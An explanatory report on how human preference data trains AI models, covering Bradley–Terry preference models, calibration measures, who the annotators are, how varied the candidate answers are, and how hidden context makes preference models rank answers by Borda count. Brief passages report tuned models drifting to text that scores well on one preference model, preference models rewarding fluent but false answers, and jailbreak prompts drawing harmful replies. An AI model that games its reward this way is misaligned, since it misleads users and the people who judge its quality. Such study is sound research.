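# Whose Preferences Train AI Models, and How Well Calibrated the Models Are

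## How a preference model is built and what calibration means

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a vast body of existing text makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering people well. Developers close that gap in a later phase of training, where human preferences are one of the main sources of data. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and developers tune the model towards the kind of answer people pick. They usually do this with a second model, the preference model (many authors call it a reward model), which gives every answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer.

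Annotators make these choices, and all the annotators behind one dataset form its annotator pool. The pool is small compared with the public that later uses the model, and its members disagree with one another. A prediction such as "70% of people will prefer this answer" can therefore be wrong even for the annotators, or right for them but wrong for everyone else. Both are failures of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

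### From one choice to a tuned model

The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is older than today's chatbots. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, trace it to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who learned a reward from human choices for simple robotics and Atari games. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to chat and open-ended writing in 2022.

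Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described each step as they carried it out at the AI company Anthropic. An annotator, in their case a paid crowdworker, types a message to the model, perhaps a request for help with a letter. The screen shows two answers. The annotator picks the more helpful and honest one, the conversation goes on from there, and at the model's next turn the same choice comes round again. (In a separate set of conversations the annotators tried to provoke harmful answers, and picked the more harmful of the two.)

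A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which an annotator has picked as better. In Bai and colleagues' interface, annotators could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the pairs with the weakest mark and counted all remaining choices equally, so mild and strong preferences look the same in the training data, and most near-ties are left out. Their main dataset had about 140,000 pairs.

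The preference model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, the score r(x, y). The number means nothing alone. Add ten to every score and no prediction changes, because only differences count. The formula that turns a difference into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who used it in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons:

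P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

When the scores are equal, Δ is 0 and the probability is 50%. When the difference is 0.85, e^(−0.85) is about 0.427, so the probability is 1 / 1.427, or 70%. Doubling the difference to 1.7 raises the probability only to 85%, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. Elo chess ratings use the same curve. Bai and colleagues report that one unit of preference score equals about 174 Elo points, so a 70% favourite is about 148 points ahead.

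Fitting the model means adjusting it until the choices that annotators really made come out as probable as possible. In practice the developers minimise the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all N pairs:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

When a model scores one answer 0.85 higher than another, it predicts a 70% chance that the annotator will choose the higher-scored answer. The loss is 0.36 if the annotator does and 1.21 if not. If the model gives that same difference to 100 pairs, and annotators choose the higher-scored answer in 70 of them, the average loss is 0.611. A difference of 2, which means a predicted 88%, would raise the average to 0.727, and a difference of zero would raise it to 0.693. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share. This is why such training can be expected to produce some calibration,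 though a model that fits its training pairs too closely can still be overconfident on new ones.

Then comes the tuning. The language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Unchecked, this tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge a price for moving away from the starting model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective, which the training tries to make as large as possible:

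average score − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the price of moving.

Drift remains a problem in practice. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained one preference model on each half, tuned a language model to score well on one, and tracked its scores on the other. The two sets of scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for tuning scored the answers higher than the independent one did, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to that preference model.

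Direct methods leave out the separate preference model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. As Ziems and colleagues outline it, DPO computes the loss directly from the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. Under the objective above, the best possible tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). Solving for the score gives β × log(tuned probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for both answers and cancels in the difference. DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the preference pairs with the same log loss. The tuned model then contains an implied preference model, and one can check its calibration in the same way.

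### AI judges and written rubrics

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. For tasks without such a check, developers increasingly use a language model as judge. In an early version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model compares answers against them. The more recent form is the rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria, consisting at its most detailed of yes-or-no questions. Shan and Shao give a basic formula in which the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. If the task is to shorten a letter, "stays under 200 words" might have a weight of 1 and "keeps the date of the appointment" a weight of 3. An answer that is short enough but omits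 the date then scores 1 out of 4.

As of late 2026, developers differ in how much they still rely on human annotation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it no longer uses conventional preference models. Instead, the language model itself grades answers against rubrics, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations." For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), released in September, the company built automated pipelines that produce tasks with reference solutions and reward signals. It attributes essentially all of the gains to the scale and quality of that material and to automatically built practice environments. That same month, Anthropic's system card (a published safety and capability assessment) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still listed "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes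 rubrics and preference pairs as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

Developers also use rubrics to label preference pairs, and use preference pairs to train the models that write rubrics. Models trained with rubrics reportedly follow instructions better, but *JudgmentBench* points out that direct comparisons of the two methods in expert fields have been scarce, because there was a lack of experts who had done both rubric and preference work on the same tasks. Rubrics still depend on people's preferences, because somebody decided that the date matters three times as much as the length, or trained a judge on the choices of people who thought so.

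### Calibration and accuracy

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains calibration with weather forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it will rain on about 70% of them. Similarly, if a calibrated preference model gives one answer about a 70% chance of being chosen in each of many pairs, annotators will choose that answer in about 70% of them. If they choose it in only 60%, the model is overconfident, and if they choose it in 80%, it is underconfident.

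Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer, whatever probability it gave. Multiplying every score by three leaves accuracy unchanged, because the sign of each score difference stays the same, but it turns every 70% prediction into a 93% prediction. It also affects tuning, where tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting β to a third. Conversely, a model that gives 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the answers is random, but it can't help predict which answer will be chosen.

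The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Say a preference model has made predictions for 200 pairs. In 100 of them it gave the favoured answer 90%, and annotators chose that answer 80 times. In the other 100 it gave 60%, and annotators agreed 60 times. Then

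ECE = (100/200) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the annotator chose the favoured answer and 0 if not. Of the 100 predictions made at 90%, the 80 correct ones add 0.01 each and the 20 wrong ones add 0.81 each. Of the 100 made at 60%, the 60 correct ones add 0.16 each and the 40 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 41, and dividing by the 200 predictions gives a Brier score of 0.205. Lower is better for both measures.

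It helps to set this model beside two others that favour the same answers in the same 200 pairs:

| Predicted probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one half, 60% for the other | 70% | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| 80% for one half, 60% for the other | 70% | 0 | 0.200 |
| 70% for every pair | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |

The three models have the same accuracy. The flat 70% model has a perfect ECE, although its predictions don't distinguish easy pairs from close ones. Its Brier score is the worst of the three, behind even the overconfident model's, because the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the predictions make this distinction. Pavlovic gives a similar warning with ten pictures, seven of them of cats. A model that answers "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero.

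ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five equal bins and gets an ECE of about 0.10. Sorting the same predictions into ten bins gives about 0.18, or 0.24 if a prediction of exactly 70% goes into the upper bin instead of the lower. Nine predictions is a toy case, but small groups of annotators can also leave a researcher with few predictions in each bin, which makes ECE sensitive to the choice of bins in the same way.

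A reliability diagram shows how calibration varies across predicted probabilities, which a single figure can't. It plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For the 200 pairs above, the 60% bin is on the diagonal, but the model is overconfident in the 90% bin, where the observed frequency is 80%.

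Bai and colleagues drew a similar diagram, with the score difference along the bottom and the Bradley–Terry curve in place of the diagonal. A preference model trained only on the helpfulness choices followed the curve very closely, while one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly underconfident. That is a good result, but it applies to new pairs from the same crowdworkers, with near-ties already removed. Bai and colleagues also wrote that one can predict users' reactions from the scores only if those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution", and only within the range of scores they had tested. Tuning pushes answers' scores towards the top of that range and beyond it.

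### Three questions under one name

Researchers use the word calibration for at least three comparisons, and results for one say little about the others.

One kind of calibration compares a preference model's probabilities with people's votes. When the votes come from all the annotators behind a dataset, this is pool calibration. The usual check averages over many pairs, so errors on one pair can cancel errors on another. Pavlovic describes a stricter version that compares the prediction for each item with its vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose each option. This version requires many annotators per item, but most preference datasets have one or a few. When annotators disagree, there is also no single right label to score against, and the standard measures become misleading.

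Confidence calibration measures how closely a language model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct, regardless of which answers people prefer. That confidence is a probability, either computed from the probabilities of the words in the answer or written out in the text ("I am 90% sure").

The remaining comparison, distributional match, is how closely the spread of a model's scores or outputs over the possible answers resembles the spread of views in a population. If four people in ten hold a view, a model that matches the population expresses it, or rates it highest, about four times in ten. Such a match is often undesirable for questions of fact.

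Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" One answer is twelve minutes, for a firm yolk, and the other is six minutes, for a runny one. Both are sound advice, and 60 of the annotators prefer the firm-yolk answer. If the preference model gives that answer a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41, its prediction exactly matches the vote share for this pair.

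Suppose a language model starts out giving the two answers equally often and is then tuned on those scores. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β). With β at 1, the tuned model recommends the firm yolk 60% of the time, in line with the votes. With β at 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. The preference model is the same in both cases and contains no error, but in the second case the tuned model recommends the runny yolk only 2% of the time, although 40% of the votes favored it. The tuned model fails on distributional match because the training objective rewards the more popular answer and the weak penalty does little to limit how often the model gives it.

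The same tuned model can still be calibrated, because calibration doesn't depend on how people like their eggs. If the model gives 95% confidence to the claim that a yolk is firm after twelve minutes, that confidence is calibrated when 95% of all the claims it makes at that level are true.

Votes and truth can also pull apart. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, and found that they nevertheless often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. A preference model that predicts those choices well is calibrated to the votes, and it rewards false information. In one test case their preference models strongly favoured a polished but subtly wrong account of how Americans elect a president over a plain admission of not knowing. (Anthropic researchers had written the wrong answer by hand, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.)

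A preference model's prediction of votes can also be wrong when the annotators differ from the target population, the people whose preferences the model should predict or serve. In the egg example, suppose 60% of the annotators like a firm yolk, but only 35% of the target population do. The model's 60% is then correct for the annotators but 25 percentage points too high for the target population. Testing the model on new choices from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the error, because the test data would leave out the same people as the training data.

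## Whose preferences are recorded, and between which answers

Opinion pollsters also have to worry about the difference between the people who answer and the people they want to know about, and their terms apply to annotator pools too. The people they want to know about are the target population. The sampling frame is the list that pollsters recruit from, such as a register, a panel or a website's list of workers, and it includes only some of the target population. The sample is the people on that list who are invited and take part.

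Every step leaves some people out. People outside the frame cannot take part. Sampling from the frame adds chance error, and those who accept the invitation may differ from those who ignore it. A larger sample reduces only the chance error. In the egg example, 60% of the annotators but only 35% of the target population like a firm yolk. In 19 out of 20 random samples of 100 annotators from the same frame, the result would fall within about 10 percentage points of 60%. With samples of 10,000, it would fall within about 1 point, but the 25-point error would remain.

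Somebody also has to decide who belongs in the target population. Users are the obvious candidates, but Ziems and colleagues add people who don't use a model but are affected by it. When a doctor has a model write up consultation notes, the patients have a stake in how it writes, but they are unlikely to be asked to compare two drafts. Ziems and colleagues also point out that a client or project manager often chooses which values the labels should express, so annotators don't always decide what "better" means.

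*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually full figures for each step. The researchers wanted ratings from around the world and recruited through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. In the countries they could use, Prolific had 111,572 workers who were fluent in English. To avoid filling the sample with expatriates, they also required people to live in the country where they were born, which left 100,585. Of these, 69% were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa, and Asia, excluding Israel, had only 32. The researchers set quotas to even out the regions, but these couldn't add people who weren't in Prolific's eligible pool. Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, none lived in India, Nigeria or Brazil, and 104 never went on to rate a model's answers.

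### Annotator pools and the public

Early pools were much smaller. Forty contractors compared answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 model in which OpenAI applied preference training to a general assistant. Nineteen of them filled in a demographic survey, which Kirk and colleagues compared with surveys from other early projects. Nearly three quarters of the nineteen were under 35, and all but two had a university degree. More lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh than in the United States. Everyone in Anthropic's main pool that year lived in the United States, and everyone in DeepMind's lived in the United Kingdom.

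OpenAssistant (2023) relied on volunteers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAssistant's text as mostly English and Spanish, and counts it among the datasets with unrepresentative annotators. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, is one of the more recent datasets that a large developer has described in detail.

| Annotator pool | Date | Who | Countries and languages |
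|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 40 contractors | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, seven other countries |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Volunteers | Mostly English and Spanish |
| PRISM | Collected 2023 | 1,500 paid crowdworkers | 38 countries of residence, 48% US or UK; 99% of text in English |
| Community Alignment (Meta) | Published 2026 | 3,603 paid annotators | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; 66% of comparisons not in English |

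Meta hired its annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Prolific workers got £9 an hour for PRISM. Some other developers, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, mention human annotators only briefly and don't say where those people live or what languages they speak.

Some preference data comes from users. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, for example, compare the answers of different models. Kirk and colleagues describe such collections as drawn from narrow communities and leaning towards coding and similar tasks. Developers have also asked the public for views on how a model should behave, rather than for choices between two answers to one prompt. Anthropic did this for its Collective Constitutional AI project in 2023, and Meta did it in a community forum that Stanford researchers reported on in 2024.

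More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Community Alignment covers only Portuguese among those three.

When ChatGPT came out, about 80% of its users had typically masculine first names, according to an OpenAI study reported by Quartz. By June 2025, more than half had typically feminine ones. OpenAI found the same worldwide in 2026, but in some countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali, use is still concentrated among people with masculine names.

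Users are also young. People under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), although the share from older users is growing. In France and Czechia, the share from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. India, one of ChatGPT's largest markets, is younger than the world average, and 18-to-24-year-olds send more messages there than any other age group, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*. Crowdworkers may not be a bad match for users on age, since half of the PRISM annotators were under 35.

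The mismatch by country is much larger. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The rate was 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives 27.5% for the Global North and 15.4% for the Global South. The world, North and South rates imply that about 70% of users live in the South, because far more people live there. In PRISM, about 15% of annotators live in the South, nearly all of them in South Africa, Mexico or Chile.

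OpenAI and Microsoft measure the adoption gap differently. OpenAI writes that the gap is closing, while Microsoft finds it widening between North and South. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person and reports relative growth, which is fastest in Africa and Asia. A country can grow fast from a low base while falling further behind in percentage points.

OpenAI's figures also have gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains that they cover individual accounts but not those of companies and schools, that they use the ages users chose to report, and that OpenAI infers gender from first names, leaving out ambiguous ones. Both sides of the comparison, OpenAI's June figures and PRISM, exclude people under 18. They also miss people who can't use AI. Nearly four billion people lack the basics for it, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, and countries such as Malawi and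 Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, have lower adoption even after adjusting for income and internet access. Whether people without access belong in the target population depends on whether the model is meant for today's users or for everyone it may eventually reach.

Leaving out a group of people also leaves out the topics they ask about. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the clearest differences were between age groups. In Pakistan, the share of conversations about programming and technology was between 10 and 29 percentage points higher among people aged 18 to 25 than among those aged 36 and over. In Brazil, the gap for education was similar, between 9 and 22 points. A pool without these younger users would contain few choices between answers to the kinds of prompts they write, whether or not their preferences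 differ from other people's.

### PRISM and the choice of who decides

PRISM's annotators first described themselves and how they thought a model should behave. Those who went on to the second stage had about six conversations each: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models, out of a set of 21, answered the opening message. The annotator rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the annotator the number. Nobody told the annotators what a good answer was. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the annotator's profile.

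The 1,500 annotators were born in 75 countries, the figure usually used to describe the dataset, but they lived in 38. About 65% were White and 59% had a degree. Thirty-one were Muslim and five were Hindu. Regional labels can mislead, because 47 of the 50 people from the "Middle East" were born in Israel. Kirk and colleagues knowingly accepted some of the skew because they wanted census-matched samples from at least two countries, and Prolific offered these only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Even these samples needed correction by resampling, which reduced the American one to 230 people. It still had too many White participants, and its shares of particular groups were off by up to about 7 percentage points.

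Nearly all the annotators wanted factual answers, rating their importance at 89 out of 100 on average. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values or culture, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. So only some people outside the usual pool want a model that shares their outlook.

The models' rankings also varied with who was asked. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among annotators from Africa than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those from the United States. But rankings also varied between random groups of 100 people, with first place spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so part of any difference between small groups is due to chance.

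Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a few people choose for everyone. They drew a panel from the American sample, found the model its members rated highest on average, and imposed that model on the whole sample. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others had 100 members from one group only: men, White people, or people aged 45 and over. The researchers repeated the draws many times and measured welfare both by the average rating people gave the imposed model and by how often they rated it highest in an opening turn. They counted one kind of panel as better than another if, for every level of welfare, it was at least as likely to reach that level.

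Small panels more often picked a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 men did worse for the American sample than mixed panels of 100. White panels appeared to do better than mixed panels for the sample as a whole, but they left non-White people worse off.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70 White people rate model A at 80 and model B at 70, while 30 non-White people rate A at 50 and B at 70. A wins on average, 71 to 70, although the smaller group rates it 20 points below B. A White panel picks A every time, whereas a small mixed panel will sometimes pick B by chance and so score slightly lower on the overall average. The real result is also weakened by the American sample, which had too many White people in it and so tilted "the population as a whole" towards the White panel's preferences.

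No panel could have satisfied everyone, because no model was everyone's first choice. The best model for the American sample was the top choice 45% of the time when people saw it next to three random rivals, and the figure would have to be lower against all 20 rivals at once. The experiment treats the choice as one between whole models, which is cruder than preference training, where a developer can change the answers to one kind of prompt and leave the rest alone. Still, the same conflict arises in preference training on any prompt where people want different answers, if the preference model scores answers the same way for everyone.

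### The answers on offer

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would prefer secular advice about giving grief time.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes the difficulty easy to see. Suppose an answer's score is its general quality q plus a weight w times s, where s is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one. The difference between two answers is then

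Δ = (q_A − q_B) + w × (s_A − s_B)

If both answers are secular, s_A − s_B is zero and w has no effect on which one people choose. The choices then carry no information about how much people value a religious answer, even with a million annotators who match the population perfectly.

To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues gave people and models the same 60 everyday prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each respondent saw 20 of the prompts in a local language (in India, Hindi or English) and picked one of four answers. The researchers prepared three of the answers, one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model.

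The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression and individual autonomy. A choice at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a choice at the other end 0. Most people's average scores across prompts were near the middle, but in every country substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of values.

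Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular, self-expression side. Of the people, 41% scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The rest were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model.

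This measure favors the models by counting a person as matched even if most models score far from them, but the main analysis works against the models by leaving out every case where a respondent preferred the default Llama answer. On answers whose values the researchers had already labelled, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi, so the 41% describes only the models' English answers.

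For preference data, the important figure is how often a set of four answers includes one that expresses different values. Developers usually produce such a set by sampling, or running the model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Only 15% of the sets that Zhang and colleagues produced this way had at least one traditional answer, and 30% had a survival-oriented one. Adjusting the randomness did not reliably raise these percentages, because different words can still express the same values.

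Their remedy is to ask one model for all four answers at once, telling it to write "four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%, although the instruction named neither. If a traditional answer were equally likely for every prompt, ordinary sampling would need about 23 answers per set to reach 60%, which is more than an annotator would want to read.

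Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a model could learn from the more varied sets. They paired PRISM's opening prompts with three kinds of answers: ordinary samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that one model had written together. GPT-4o picked the preferred answer in each comparison according to one value at a time, for example always choosing the more traditional answer. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value, using example prompts, DPO and two other training methods, and had GPT-4o compare the results with the untuned models. With either of the first two kinds of answers, the steered models won about half the time, as expected by chance. With answers written together, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

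Because the same judge labelled the training data and graded the outcome, this experiment shows that the preference became learnable, but not that people with traditional values would like the tuned model. It also shows why PRISM's range of annotators and its 21 models are not enough. The models differ in style and skill, but their answers are mostly the same on these two dimensions.

Community Alignment applies the remedy on a large scale, with 3,603 annotators making 233,319 comparisons, each among four answers. In the opening turn, a model wrote three of the answers together, and the fourth was a default Llama answer. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can compute a vote share instead of relying on a single choice. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and having more comparisons per person helps researchers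 study individuals.

When a model is asked for diverse values, the range of answers depends on what the model treats as diverse. Even with this instruction, 40% of the sets in the first study had no traditional answer. Getting answers that vary outside the two dimensions, such as in bluntness or length, may require other instructions.

### Whether people have the preferences they record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the assumption, made so far in this report, that an annotator who picks an answer always has a preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Converse used the term non-attitudes for answers that people give to be cooperative, without having a view. Later psychologists found that people also construct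 preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, someone may approve of a treatment with a 90% survival rate but reject the same treatment when the doctor describes it as having 10% mortality.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%). The median rate per annotator in PRISM was higher, at 56%, but it gives someone with a single pair as much weight as someone with many, so the 20% better describes the data as a whole.

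Some ratings are hard to explain as considered judgement. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons, though they stayed within 15 points in 71%.

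The researchers also sorted 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated the same answer twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Because these cases were chosen for being inconsistent, the percentages don't apply to recorded preferences in general.

A shift in ratings is also weaker evidence than a reversed choice. PRISM's annotators moved a slider without seeing the number, and a person in a bad mood may rate all four answers 20 points lower without changing their order. A preference pair built from those ratings would be the same. Testing whether choices change requires showing people the same pair twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most preference datasets contain no such repeats.

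Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only noise around a shared view, it should not push ratings in one direction. Part of the link may have a simpler explanation, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Harsh raters will therefore look consistent whether or not they have thought harder. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a preference model. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost nothing about who was inconsistent, so developers couldn't use them to screen annotators in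 advance.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistencies, so better quality control wouldn't remove them all. The inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks, and they varied with the wording and content of the prompts. They partly accept a second objection, that preference models already allow for noise because the Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities rather than certain choices. If a person would choose A over B in 75% of situations, that is a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it. But they object that the choices of people who have no view at all, or whose choice depends on the order or wording of the answers, are treated the same way.

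Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive, and each may apply their meaning consistently. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in taste, although it comes from reading the word differently. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, but no instruction should remove a real difference in values.

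A vote share can't distinguish fixed differences between people from a slight preference they all share. If 60 of 100 annotators choose the firm-yolk answer, 60 may always like their eggs firm and 40 never, or all 100 may lean slightly towards firm and choose it six times in ten. With one choice per person, the two pools can produce the same data. Knowing who was asking would let a model give everyone the answer they want in the first pool, but it wouldn't help in the second.

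## What one preference model learns from people who disagree

A preference model trained on the votes of the two egg pools has no way to tell them apart, because it doesn't know who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context: anything that influences an annotator's choice but that the preference model doesn't receive. For a fixed prompt, they write the value of an answer as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context. The model's score r(a) depends on the answer alone, and training sees only the resulting choices:

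p(a, b) = share of all cases z in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), counting ties as half

The variable z is often the annotator's identity, but it can also be the day of the week, a passing mood or the instruction the annotator was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which contains separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, to test the effect of instructions. They trained one preference model on each kind of judgement and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 52% of cases, the harmlessness model in 4% and the combined model in 25%. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, while the combined model picked it 68% of the time.

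In the original data, most harmlessness prompts were provocations, so a model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. To hide this context, the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what a Bradley–Terry model does with hidden context. It ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a model that is free to give each answer any score. (It also allows a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best set of scores exists.)

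The proof is short. At the lowest possible loss, nudging any one score up or down no longer helps. Leaving the penalty aside, this happens for an answer a when

average over b of the predicted chance that a beats b = average over b of p(a, b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with the score of a, along the same curve for every answer, because all answers face the same opponents (counting an answer's match against itself as a tie). An answer with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The theorem shows that the ranking follows the Borda count even when that assumption is false.

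Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Halpern and colleagues call the winner a compromise and report the standard complaint that the rule rewards blandness.

Real preference models don't meet all the assumptions behind the Borda result. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the result needs unrestricted scores, but in a real model one network scores the answers to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. When a score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank an answer below another that every annotator liked less, which Borda count never does. DPO doesn't avoid the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO's implied scores are no substitute for "a theory of whose preferences count."

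### How much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the rest, that information may decide whether they can afford college. The original example has no utilities, but it is easy to supply some:

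| | Other content | Aid information |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 80% of users | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 20% of users | 0 | 10 |
| Average value | 0.8 | 2 |
| Vote share | 80% | 20% |

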